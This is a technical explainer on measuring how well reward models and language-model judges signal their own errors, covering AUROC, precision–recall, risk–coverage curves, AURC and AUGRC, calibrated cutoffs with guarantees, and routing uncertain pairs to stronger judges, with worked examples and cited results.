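
Confidence can match accuracy on average and still fail to separate wrong verdicts from correct ones. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) gives an example from a language model acting as a judge, which reads a prompt and two responses and names the better one. The paper compares two confidence figures for the same verdicts by Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench, a set of response pairs with human preferences. One is the confidence the model stated when prompted, and the other is the probability it assigned to its answer. The stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.096 against 0.185), but it separated wrong verdicts from correct ones no better than chance, while the probability did much better.

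AUROC measures this ability to separate. It is the probability that a random wrong verdict has a higher uncertainty score than a random correct one, with ties counted as half. A score that puts every wrong verdict above every correct one has an AUROC of 1, and a score unrelated to errors has an AUROC of 0.5. In the example above, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.484, and the probability had one of 0.741. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), a survey of how researchers test uncertainty scores for language models, found AUROC in about 60% of papers, more than any other measure.

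The running example has 300 wrong verdicts and 700 correct ones, so there are 210,000 pairs of one wrong and one correct verdict. The table shows in how many of these pairs the wrong verdict has the higher uncertainty.

| Confidence | Wrong verdicts | Correct verdicts with lower uncertainty | Correct verdicts with equal uncertainty | Wins, ties counting half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 90 | 590 | 110 | 90 × 645 = 58,050 |
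| 0.65 | 80 | 470 | 120 | 80 × 530 = 42,400 |
| 0.75 | 60 | 330 | 140 | 60 × 400 = 24,000 |
| 0.85 | 45 | 175 | 155 | 45 × 252.5 = 11,362.5 |
| 0.95 | 25 | 0 | 175 | 25 × 87.5 = 2,187.5 |
| All | 300 | | | 138,000 |

AUROC is 138,000 / 210,000, or 0.657. Ties make up 19% of the comparisons. Counting them as losses would give an AUROC of 0.564, and counting them as wins would give 0.751, so the rule for ties matters a lot when a score takes only a few values.

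The number of wrong verdicts limits how precisely a test can measure AUROC. If the 1,000 pairs are independent, the standard error is about 0.018 with the 300 wrong verdicts here, and would be about 0.036 with 50.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the rescaling that cut the running example's ECE to 0.011 leaves its AUROC at 0.657. This makes it useful for comparing scores in different units, such as an ensemble's variance and one minus the confidence. It also means that a reward model with an excellent AUROC may have badly wrong probabilities. Conversely, the constant model has an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5.

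### AUROC for errors and AUROC for preferences

In work on reward models, AUROC can refer to two different numbers. The one above treats a wrong verdict as the event to detect. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026), which compares uncertainty scores for automatic grading, defines AUROC this way, as does *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025).

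The other AUROC treats "A is better than B" as the event and the reward model's probability for A as the score. It measures how well the reward model predicts preferences, which depends mostly on accuracy. On the running example, with a flipped copy of each pair included, the preference AUROC is 0.766. The constant model gets 0.70, exactly its accuracy. A reader who sees an AUROC of 0.70 for a reward model therefore needs to know which event the tester chose.

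### Confident and unconfident verdicts

Some uses need a yes-or-no decision about each verdict, such as whether to send it to a human. *RewardUQ* applies its test of non-overlapping reward intervals and sorts verdicts into a two-by-two table. If every response in the running example has an uncertainty u of 0.4 and β is 1, the intervals separate when the margin exceeds 0.8, which is true of the three most confident groups.

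| | Confident | Unconfident | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 470 | 230 | 700 |
| Wrong | 130 | 170 | 300 |

The paper reduces this table to a ranking score:

RS_α = CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT)

CT and CF are the numbers of confident correct and confident wrong verdicts, T and F are the numbers of all correct and all wrong verdicts, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α = 0, the score is the share of correct verdicts that are confident minus the share of wrong verdicts that are confident, which here is 470/700 − 130/300, or 0.238. With α = 1, it is CT minus CF, divided by the number of pairs, or 0.34. The researchers use α = 0.2, which gives 0.323.

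*RewardUQ* describes the α = 0 version as conceptually related to Youden's index, a 1950 measure of how well a diagnostic test performs. The index is the share of sick people a test flags minus the share of healthy people it flags. If wrong verdicts replace sick people and being unconfident counts as a flag, the two are the same number: 170/300 − 230/700 is also 0.238.

The researchers point out that models can get the same RS₀ even if they differ in error rate or in how often they are confident. In their example, a model is confident in 40 of 100 correct verdicts and 2 of 10 wrong ones, so it scores 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. A model that is confident in 42 of 105 correct verdicts and 1 of 5 wrong ones also scores 0.2, with half as many errors. So does a model that is confident in 70 of 100 correct verdicts and 5 of 10 wrong ones, because both shares are 0.3 higher than in the first model. Similarly,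 doubling β in the running example moves the group at confidence 0.75 into the unconfident column, which lowers both shares by 0.2 and leaves RS₀ at 0.238.

Setting α to 0.2 brings accuracy into the score and removes these exact ties, but a model can then raise its score by becoming confident in everything. The model with 100 correct and 10 wrong verdicts has an RS₀.₂ of 0.33, which would rise to 0.65 if all its intervals shrank to zero width. At 91% accuracy, the formula rewards confidence in any group of verdicts that is more than 77% correct, including groups well below the model's average. A high ranking score on an easy test set may therefore reflect accuracy rather than useful uncertainty. The full two-by-two table is more informative and takes up hardly any more space.

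In the *RewardUQ* experiments, the Bayesian output layer had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small output networks beat it after training on UltraFeedback. Both methods leave the underlying language model frozen, and both did much better when that model was already a reward model. When they started from general Qwen3 models, they fell behind the two methods that also train the language model. The choice of starting model therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of uncertainty method. Because the ranking score combines accuracy with the quality of the uncertainty estimates, some of the advantage of starting from a reward model must come from higher accuracy.

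### Precision and the error rate

Suppose a tester flags the 200 least confident verdicts in the running example. The flags catch 90 of the 300 errors, a recall of 30%. They also mark 110 of the 700 correct verdicts, a false-flag rate of 15.7%. Precision, the share of flagged verdicts that are wrong, is 90 of 200, or 45%.

Plotting recall against the false-flag rate for every possible cutoff gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUROC is the area under it. Both rates are shares within one class of verdict, so neither depends on how common errors are. Precision does:

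precision = eR / (eR + (1 − e)F)

Here e is the error rate, R is recall and F is the false-flag rate. In the last column of the next table, R and F are the same as in the running example, but only 5% of verdicts are wrong.

| Flag verdicts with confidence up to | Recall | False-flag rate | Precision at 30% errors | Precision at 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 30.0% | 15.7% | 45.0% | 9.1% |
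| 0.65 | 56.7% | 32.9% | 42.5% | 8.3% |
| 0.75 | 76.7% | 52.9% | 38.3% | 7.1% |
| 0.85 | 91.7% | 75.0% | 34.4% | 6.0% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 100% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

AUROC is 0.657 at both error rates. But a human reviewer who checks the verdicts at confidence 0.55 would find errors in almost half of them at the higher rate and in about one in eleven at the lower rate. That difference could easily determine whether the review is worth paying for.

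A precision–recall curve shows this difference because it plots precision at each level of recall. Average precision, also called AUPRC, is a common summary of the curve that weights the precision at each cutoff by the recall gained there. In the running example, it is 0.40 at a 30% error rate and 0.077 at 5%. A useless score would get 0.30 and 0.05, so AUPRC can't be interpreted without the error rate.

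When one class is much rarer than the other, AUPRC is a good measure only if the rare class is the one to detect. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the preferred measure for such data. Badshah and colleagues treat correct verdicts as the event, so a useless score gets an AUPRC equal to the accuracy. One of their judges was Skywork-Critic, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to compare responses. On RewardBench, its stated confidence had an AUROC of exactly 0.500, no better than chance, and an AUPRC of 0.885, the same as its accuracy. On MT-Bench, a much better uncertainty score, with an AUROC of 0.710, had almost the same AUPRC, 0.890.

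The 5% column makes the questionable assumption that errors become rarer while the distributions of uncertainty scores for wrong and correct verdicts each stay the same. Under this assumption, verdicts at confidence 0.55 would be right 91% of the time, so the reward model would be severely underconfident. This could happen, for instance, on pairs of similar responses, where the margins are small but usually favor the better response. Often, though, the error rate falls because a test contains more pairs on which the reward model is both confident and right, which has quite different effects.

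### Easy pairs

We can add 1,000 easy pairs to the running example. The reward model has a confidence of 0.99 on each and gets 10 wrong, so it is perfectly calibrated on these pairs. Its verdicts and confidence on the original pairs stay the same.

| | Original 1,000 pairs | With 1,000 easy pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 30% | 15.5% |
| AUROC | 0.657 | 0.840 |
| ECE | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| Precision of flags at confidence 0.55 | 45% | 45% |
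| AUPRC, with wrong verdicts as the event | 0.40 | 0.39 |

AUROC rises because most of the new comparisons are trivial. There are now 310 wrong and 1,690 correct verdicts, which make 523,900 comparisons. In 57% of these, a wrong verdict from the original pairs is compared with a correct verdict from the easy pairs, and the wrong one always has the higher uncertainty. The 210,000 comparisons among the original pairs still give an AUROC of 0.657. ECE halves because it is an average, and half the pairs now contribute zero.

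AUPRC barely changes because the flags fall on the same 200 pairs as before. The easy pairs cut the false-flag rate from 15.7% to 6.5%, so using the old R and F in the precision formula with the new error rate of 15.5% would wrongly predict a precision of only 26%. A tester therefore can't predict precision from the error rate alone and has to know what kind of pairs changed it.

Easy pairs can also reverse a comparison between methods. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) compared a judge's stated confidence with a probe, a small linear model that predicts from the judge's internal state whether its verdict is correct. For one judge with 8 billion parameters, the stated confidence had an ECE of 0.263 on JudgeBench, a difficult set of pairs with objectively correct answers, and 0.007 on RewardBench. The probe had an ECE of 0.135 on JudgeBench and 0.190 on RewardBench.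 A test on RewardBench alone would therefore have favored stated confidence, even though it did worse on the hard pairs. They attribute the reversal to the judges' higher accuracy on RewardBench, which makes a judge that habitually claims high confidence look well calibrated.

The best remedy is to report AUROC and precision separately for each level of difficulty. Some test sets come with difficulty levels. One is RM-Bench, which *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes. The two responses in a pair may differ by a single wrong word. Normal pairs match in style, while in hard pairs the worse response has the better style. For other data, a tester can group pairs by source, task or how often other reward models get them wrong. Grouping them by the tested model's own confidence would remove the differences AUROC is supposed to measure.

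A tester can also use the results by level to estimate performance on the mix expected in use. If nine in ten pairs are like the easy ones above, the error rate will be 3.9%. Flagging verdicts at confidence 0.55 will then cover 2% of all pairs, with a precision of 45%, and will catch 23% of errors. This assumes that pairs within each level resemble those in the test. A labelled sample from actual use is safer if the tester can get one.

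### The same reward models on different test sets

The 5% error rate in the precision table is realistic for some test sets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that the best models had exceeded 95% accuracy on RewardBench (an error rate under 5%), while the best reward model on JudgeBench reached only 64.3% (an error rate of about 36%).

Those figures may come from different models. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran the same 17 reward models on five test sets, and the table shows the results for three of the models, converted to error rates. The first two were trained on the same data, with the same learning rate and number of passes, but started from different language models with 8 billion parameters. The third was made deliberately bad by training it on reversed preferences.

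| Test set | Error rate from guessing | Started from Llama 3.1 Instruct | Started from Tulu 3 SFT | Reversed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 50% | 10.7% | 21.2% | 45.8% |
| RM-Bench | 50% | 29.6% | 33.1% | 49.3% |
| PPE, human preferences | 50% | 36.5% | 36.5% | 49.1% |
| PPE, correctness | 50% | 35.8% | 39.2% | 47.9% |
| RewardBench 2 | 75% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 77.9% |

PPE is a benchmark that has one part made of votes by chatbot users and another made of answers that a program can check. The Llama-based model's error rate is more than three times as high on the human votes as on RewardBench. Of the first two models, the Llama-based one makes half as many errors on RewardBench, but the two are level on the human votes. If the uncertainty score had the same recall and false-flag rate as in the first row of the precision table, its flags for the Llama-based model would have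 a precision of 19% on RewardBench and 52% on the human votes.

The error rate from guessing depends on the benchmark's format. On most RewardBench 2 prompts, the model must pick the one correct response among four, so a guess is wrong 75% of the time. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes RM-Bench as having three better and three worse responses for each prompt. If a tester pairs better responses with worse ones, a guess is wrong the usual 50% of the time. The model trained on reversed preferences is close to guessing in every row, even though its error rate is much higher on RewardBench 2 than elsewhere.

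An error rate among four responses is therefore not comparable with an error rate on pairs. To choose correctly among four, a reward model has to rank the correct response above three others. If those three comparisons were independent, an error rate of 30.5% would correspond to an error rate of only 11% on each. Because all three involve the same correct response, they are not independent, and the true figure for pairs lies between 11% and 30.5%. Even the 30.5% is approximate, since RewardBench 2 includes a category with several correct answers, which it scores differently. The uncertainty score also needs a new definition, and a natural choice is the margin between the two highest-scoring responses, with a smaller margin meaning more uncertainty.

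### Comparing two reward models

Two reward models tested on the same pairs make different mistakes, so their AUROCs measure how well uncertainty detects different sets of errors. The more accurate model can easily have the lower AUROC.

Suppose a developer improves the reward model in the running example. The new model corrects 60 of the 90 errors at confidence 0.55 and 50 of the 80 at confidence 0.65, makes no new ones, and has the same confidence as before on every pair. The error rate falls from 30% to 19%, and at any cutoff the unflagged verdicts contain no more errors than before. Yet AUROC falls from 0.657 to 0.494, because the corrected errors were the easiest to detect and most of the remaining ones have high confidence.

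The new model is worse in one respect, because its confidence no longer helps anyone find its errors, but it would still be unreasonable to prefer the old model. AUROC is most useful for comparing several uncertainty scores on one fixed set of verdicts. To compare whole reward models, a tester can send the same number of verdicts from each to a human and count the errors that remain. This count reflects both accuracy and error detection.

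Published comparisons sometimes mix differences in accuracy with differences in the quality of the uncertainty scores. Badshah and colleagues compared their own method with self-consistency, which samples five answers from the judge, takes the majority verdict and uses its share of the votes as the confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, self-consistency had an accuracy of 84.3% and an AUROC of 0.413, while their method had 73.8% and 0.685. The two AUROCs come from different sets of errors, so the difference between them doesn't measure the quality of the uncertainty scores alone. Self-consistency's AUROC is still poor, because a value below 0.5 means that it tended to be more confident in its wrong verdicts than in its correct ones. Its AUROC was 0.5 or lower in five of six comparisons across two judges and three test sets.

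### AUROC results for pairwise judges

Badshah and colleagues propose asking the judge about each pair twice, with the responses in both orders, and averaging the two probabilities. The average is near 0.5 if the judge favours whichever response comes first. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, study panels of 5 to 17 language models that decide by majority vote. Their uncertainty score combines how evenly the panel is split, how far each judge departs from what the others' answers predict and, where available, how much the answers change when the question is presented differently.

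The next table gives the AUROC of each proposed score with the error rate of the verdicts it was tested on.

| Judge | Test set | Error rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 8B | RewardBench | 9.6% | 0.795 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | MT-Bench | 22.4% | 0.710 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | Chatbot Arena | 23.4% | 0.703 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | RewardBench | 12.6% | 0.809 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chatbot Arena | 21.0% | 0.744 |
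| Qwen2.5-14B | MT-Bench | 23.4% | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 31.8% | 0.689 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | JudgeBench | 39.6% | 0.597 |
| Panel of 6 | HaluEval | 19.4% | 0.732 |
| Panel of 5 | LLMEval² | 21.0% | 0.632 |
| Panel of 17 | MMLU | 23.0% | 0.794 |
| Panel of 17 | Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 0.696 |
| Panel of 5 | LLMBar | 37.1% | 0.654 |

Chatbot Arena contains votes by chatbot users, and PKU-SafeRLHF contains pairs of responses about safety. HaluEval tests whether judges notice invented facts, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and LLMBar and LLMEval² test instruction following. None of the judges gives each response a separate score, as a standard reward model does. Skywork-Critic is the most similar to a reward model because its developers trained it for the same job.

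Both single judges have their highest AUROC on RewardBench, where they make the fewest errors, and Qwen2.5-14B has its lowest on JudgeBench, where it makes the most. Easy pairs would produce this pattern, but so would uncertainty that works worse on reasoning problems. Separate results for each level of difficulty would help distinguish these explanations. Error rate alone does not explain the differences in AUROC, since the panels on LLMEval² and MMLU have similar error rates but very different AUROCs.

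Some of these figures are also very noisy. Each LLMEval² test set has 40 items, of which about 8 have a wrong verdict, and the AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.070 across trials. JudgeBench contains 620 pairs, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.02 for the AUROC of 0.597. The judge's plain output probability, without the second ordering, had an AUROC of 0.575 on JudgeBench, so the improvement may be due to chance.

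In the panel study, AUROC depends more on the test set than on the method. The proposed score beat the best of four simpler ones on every test set, but only by 0.004 to 0.029, while its own AUROC ranged from 0.632 to 0.794 across test sets. An AUROC of 0.75 for a new method is therefore weak evidence of progress unless the paper also reports the AUROC of a simple baseline on the same verdicts.

A cutoff chosen on one test set may not keep the error rate as low on another, even when the AUROC is good. Badshah and colleagues chose cutoffs on RewardBench that kept the error rate among accepted verdicts below 10%. With the same cutoffs, 15% to 20% of accepted verdicts were wrong on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena.

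## Deciding when to withhold a verdict with risk–coverage curves

A reward model can withhold its verdict on the response pairs where it is most uncertain and leave them to a human or a stronger judge. Coverage is the share of pairs on which it gives a verdict, and selective risk is the error rate among those verdicts. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the uncertainty cutoff changes.

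If the reward model in the running example gave only its 200 verdicts at confidence 0.95, coverage would be 20% and selective risk would be 12.5%, because 25 of those verdicts are wrong. Adding the 200 verdicts at confidence 0.85 raises coverage to 40% and selective risk to 17.5%. The curve climbs to 21.7% at 60% coverage, 26.3% at 80% and 30% at full coverage, where selective risk equals the error rate. A useless uncertainty score would give a flat line at 30%, while a perfect one would keep selective risk at zero up to 70% coverage, where the correct verdicts run out.

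The curve shows that, with a modest AUROC of 0.657, withholding a fifth of the verdicts lowers the error rate by less than four percentage points. The reward model would have to withhold almost three-quarters of its verdicts to halve the error rate to 15%.

### AURC and its variants

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is selective risk averaged over all coverage levels, so lower is better. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) proposed it in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* for comparing the confidence scores of image classifiers. The running example has an AURC of 0.201 if verdicts with equal confidence enter in random order. Averaging over only the five cutoffs the model can use gives 0.216, so testers should state how they handle ties.

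If the uncertainty score is random, the accepted verdicts are a random sample at every coverage level, and about 30% of them are wrong. AURC is then 0.30, the same as the error rate. The best possible score for these verdicts would have an AURC of about 0.05, according to a formula from Geifman and colleagues:

best AURC ≈ e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e), where e is the error rate

But a reward model with a 5% error rate and random uncertainty scores also has an AURC of 0.05. AURC alone therefore can't distinguish a mediocre reward model with perfect uncertainty scores from an accurate one with useless scores.

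AURC also depends heavily on the most confident errors. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show that it is a weighted error rate, in which each wrong verdict has the weight

w = −ln(1 − G)

where G is the share of verdicts with equal or lower confidence. The weights average 1 over all verdicts, which is why a random score gives the plain error rate. In the running example, wrong verdicts have an average weight of 2.6 at confidence 0.95 and 0.11 at confidence 0.55. The 25 errors in the most confident group are a twelfth of all errors but contribute a third of the AURC. In a test of 1,000 pairs without ties, an error on the single most confident verdict would add 0.0075 to AURC, about as much as 70 errors from the least confident fifth. Zhou and colleagues also prove that AURC estimates from finite test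 sets are generally biased, although they converge on the true value as the test grows.

Geifman and colleagues tried to remove the effect of accuracy by subtracting the best possible AURC from the actual one. The difference, called excess AURC, is about 0.15 in the running example. It still depends on accuracy. A random score has an excess AURC of 0.25 at a 30% error rate and 0.049 at 5%. Excess AURC can even get worse when a model improves. For the improved reward model from the previous section, AURC falls to 0.176, but excess AURC rises from 0.150 to 0.157.

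Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that selective risk suits a single chosen cutoff but not an average over cutoffs. They average generalized risk instead, which is the share of all pairs, including withheld ones, on which the model gives a wrong verdict. In the running example, generalized risk is 2.5%, 7%, 13%, 21% and 30% at the five coverage levels. The area under this curve (AUGRC) is 0.117. In other words, averaged over coverage levels, the model gives wrong verdicts on 11.7% of all pairs. AUGRC follows directly from AUROC and the error rate:

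AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × e(1 − e) + e²/2

With a 30% error rate, AUGRC is 0.15 for a random score and 0.045 for a perfect one. It improves whenever either AUROC or accuracy improves while the other stays the same, and it correctly falls to 0.096 for the improved reward model. It weights each error by G itself, so the most confident error counts only about ten times as much as an error from the least confident fifth.

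The choice of measure also matters on real data. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, AURC ranked one method above another that had higher accuracy and higher AUROC, because the more accurate method made a few very confident errors. The images behind those errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may amplify the effect of mistakes in the reference labels.

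For a fixed set of verdicts, AUGRC ranks uncertainty scores in the same order as AUROC, because the error rate is the same for every score. AUGRC is more useful for comparing whole reward models, which also differ in accuracy.

### Risk at a fixed coverage

Any average over coverage levels includes levels that nobody would use. The table gives the selective risk for A, the uncertainty score in the running example, and B, a hypothetical second score for the same 1,000 verdicts.

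| Coverage | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| 40% | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| 60% | 21.7% | 18.3% |
| 80% | 26.3% | 22.5% |
| 100% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| AURC | 0.201 | 0.217 |
| AUGRC | 0.117 | 0.112 |

A scores better on AURC and B on AUGRC, but a developer with a particular use in mind doesn't need either metric. If humans can check a fifth of the pairs, coverage will be 80% and B is clearly better. If the developer wants only the safest fifth of the verdicts, for example as training labels, A is much better. Cattelan and Silva (2023) point out in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* that AURC can't show which model is better at a given operating point when two curves cross. Traub and colleagues recommend AUGRC for developing and benchmarking methods, and risk at a fixed coverage for a specific application.

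Models that withhold different shares of their verdicts also need to be compared at the same coverage. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second model might also reach 99% if it answered only its most confident 5%.

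At equal coverage, a lower selective risk can come from better verdicts or from better choices about which verdicts to withhold. Zhang and colleagues derive a formula that separates the two effects. At 80% coverage, the improved reward model has a selective risk of 20%, compared with 26.3% for the original. Both models withhold verdicts on the same 200 pairs, so the whole gain comes from better verdicts.

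Zhang and colleagues found much the same in language models that answer factual questions. They compared a model trained to abstain with the original model plus a separate confidence estimate. On average, the original model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions on which the trained model abstained, and 84.6% of those that the strongest confidence estimate flagged for abstention. The trained model's remaining advantage came from giving better answers.

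### Choosing a cutoff with a guarantee

A developer might want an error rate below 20% and simply pick the loosest cutoff that achieves it on a labeled set. This cutoff will often fail on new pairs, because the observed risk at the chosen cutoff may be low by luck. A safer procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside a calibration set of labeled pairs from the same source as the future pairs.
2. Choose a target risk and an acceptable probability of missing it, such as 10%.
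3. For each cutoff, count the accepted verdicts and the errors among them, and compute an upper confidence bound on selective risk from the binomial distribution.
4. Start at the strictest cutoff and loosen it until the bound exceeds the target. Use the last cutoff that passed.

The fixed order in the last step matters because a developer who tested every cutoff and kept the most convenient one that passed would have many chances to benefit from luck. The next table treats the running example as the calibration set.

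| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Observed selective risk | 90% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| 0.85 | 40% | 17.5% | 20.2% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 21.7% | 24.0% |
| 0.65 | 80% | 26.3% | 28.3% |
| 0.55 | 100% | 30.0% | 31.9% |

A target of 25% allows 60% coverage. A target of 20% allows only 20% coverage, because the bound at the second cutoff is slightly above the target. With twice as many calibration pairs and the same error rates, that bound would be 19.3%, and the developer could accept twice as many verdicts.

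### Guarantees for language-model judges

Researchers have mostly tested these guarantees on language models that act as judges. The procedure requires only a verdict and an uncertainty score, so it also works for reward models without changes.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) used it with three judges, in order of increasing cost. Mistral-7B gives the verdict if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise the pair goes to GPT-3.5-turbo and then, if needed, to GPT-4-turbo. If no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. The paper estimated confidence by prompting each judge five times with different examples of human preferences and averaging the probabilities. The guarantee assumes that calibration pairs and future pairs are independent draws from the same distribution.

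Jung and colleagues used 500 calibration pairs, accepted a 10% probability of exceeding the target risk, and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, the target risk was 10%. The system gave verdicts on 55.7% of pairs (its coverage) and met the target in 90.8% of splits. On ChatArena, a sample from Chatbot Arena, the target was 15%, coverage was 63.2%, and the system met the target in 91.0% of splits. They also tried simply taking the loosest cutoff with an observed risk below the target. With GPT-4-turbo as the only judge, this rule had similar coverage (57.7% and 60.9%) but met the target in only about half of the splits.

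Many of the withheld pairs were probably close calls. On ChatArena, an average of 82% of human annotators sided with the majority on withheld pairs, compared with 90% on accepted ones.

SCOPE, the method of Badshah and colleagues from the previous section, has a less cautious rule for choosing the cutoff. For a target risk α, each correct verdict adds α to a total and each wrong one subtracts 1 − α. SCOPE takes the loosest cutoff at which the total is at least 1. With a target of 20% in the running example, the total at 40% coverage is 330 × 0.2 − 70 × 0.8 = 10, so SCOPE would accept 40% of the verdicts, while the upper bound allows only 20% of them.

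In exchange, SCOPE's guarantee is weaker. It keeps the error rate below the target on average over possible calibration sets, whereas Jung and colleagues' guarantee holds for at least 90% of individual calibration sets. Most developers calibrate only once, so they could draw an unlucky set that leaves their error rate above the target. SCOPE also assumes that calibration and future pairs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution.

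Badshah and colleagues took 2,000 pairs without ties from each of three datasets and used half for calibration. With a target risk of 10%, the average risk over 1,000 splits was between 9.7% and 9.9%. Across four judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters, coverage ranged from 25% to 54% on MT-Bench, from 43% to 58% on Chatbot Arena, and from 59% to 98% on RewardBench. The judge with 98% coverage had an error rate of only 10.6% before it withheld anything, so it could meet the target by withholding few verdicts. Stricter targets greatly reduce coverage. Lowering the target from 10% to 5% cut Llama-3.1-70B's coverage on MT-Bench from 54% to 7%.

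For Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, SCOPE's coverage was 24.6%, compared with 10.2% for the simple rule. The simple rule also used a different uncertainty score, the judge's plain output probability, so SCOPE's threshold rule may not account for all of the improvement.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) also uses upper confidence bounds, but its judge decides whether a single answer to a factual question is correct. If the judge is too uncertain, it reads the top three web search results and tries again with a second cutoff. Badshah et al. sampled 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, used half for calibration, and accepted a 5% probability of missing the target. The next table shows coverage when Qwen3-8B judged answers from another copy of itself.

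| Dataset | 20% target, no search | 20% target, with search | 5% target, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 12% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 0% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 0% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 0% |

Searching the web greatly increased coverage with the loose target, but the method still withheld nearly every verdict with a 5% target. The proof of the guarantee assumes independent draws from one distribution and a pair of cutoffs fixed in advance. The method searches many pairs and keeps the one with the highest coverage, so the proof does not strictly apply to the main results. A stricter variant corrects for the search, but even without the correction, the average error rate stayed at or below the target for all 32 combinations of answering model, judge and dataset.

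### Where the guarantees stop

All three guarantees limit disagreement with the reference labels, which may themselves be wrong. Random label flips make even a perfect judge appear to err, so a low risk target may be out of reach. When the labels and the judge share an error, the calibration set counts it as a correct verdict, and the measured risk understates the true risk. Such shared errors are a concern in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, where a 7-billion-parameter language model made the labels for the main results by comparing each answer with a reference answer.

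The guarantees also apply only to pairs like those in the calibration set, though ordinary changes in the data can be harmless. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on responses from some chatbots and tested on responses from others, the system still met its target in more than 90% of splits, with slightly lower coverage. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches about three months later for one judge and two datasets. Fewer than half of the pages were the same, but the average error rates stayed below the target. But SCOPE's cutoffs from RewardBench failed on other datasets, as the previous section described.

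Training a policy against a reward model is a more severe change, because overoptimization produces responses that the reward model overrates, possibly with high confidence. A cutoff that kept selective risk below 10% on the initial policy's responses may therefore not do so later in training. The developer would have to recalibrate the cutoff with new labels as the policy changes.

The target applies to the average over all accepted pairs, so even if the data don't change, the error rate in one category can be much higher without showing up in the average, as with ECE.

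### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Instead of leaving withheld pairs without a verdict, a developer can send them to a slower and more accurate judge. The error rate of the combined system is then

generalized risk + (1 − coverage) × the judge's error rate on the withheld pairs

In the running example, suppose the judge gets the 200 least confident pairs and is wrong on 10% of them. The combined error rate is 21% + 2% = 23%. If it instead gets 200 random pairs, with the same 10% error rate, the combined error rate is 24% + 2% = 26%. But uncertain pairs may be harder for the judge too. If it were wrong on 25% of them, the combined error rate would also be 26%, and routing by uncertainty would be no better than routing at random.

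Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tested this idea on real data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 6,800 preference pairs. The model takes both responses together and outputs one margin, which avoids the arbitrary offsets that distort single scores. A Gaussian-process output layer adds an uncertainty score that grows with a pair's distance from the training data. Xu and colleagues used this score, rather than a small margin, as the sign of uncertainty because a better judge can help with epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty.

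The researchers sent pairs whose uncertainty exceeded a cutoff to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model that served as the judge. For comparison, they also sent it the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The table shows the accuracy of the combined system.

| Test set | Share of pairs sent to the judge | Routing by uncertainty | Random routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
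| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RM-Bench, sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs achieved 69% of the improvement from sending all of them, compared with 45% for random routing. It did so even though uncertainty correlated only weakly with accuracy. In a conference poster on the study, Xu and colleagues report correlations of −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench.

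The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, so uncertainty routing took more time than random routing for the same number of calls. At the 44% level on RM-Bench, the whole evaluation took 3,007 seconds with uncertainty routing and 2,615 with random routing. Interpolating between the random results suggests that random routing would reach about 78.5% in 3,007 seconds, which reduces the advantage from 4.8 points to about 3.4 at equal time. That is still a useful gain, but random routing is a weak baseline. Sending the judge the pairs with the smallest margins would have been a tougher comparison, and the margins require no extra computation.

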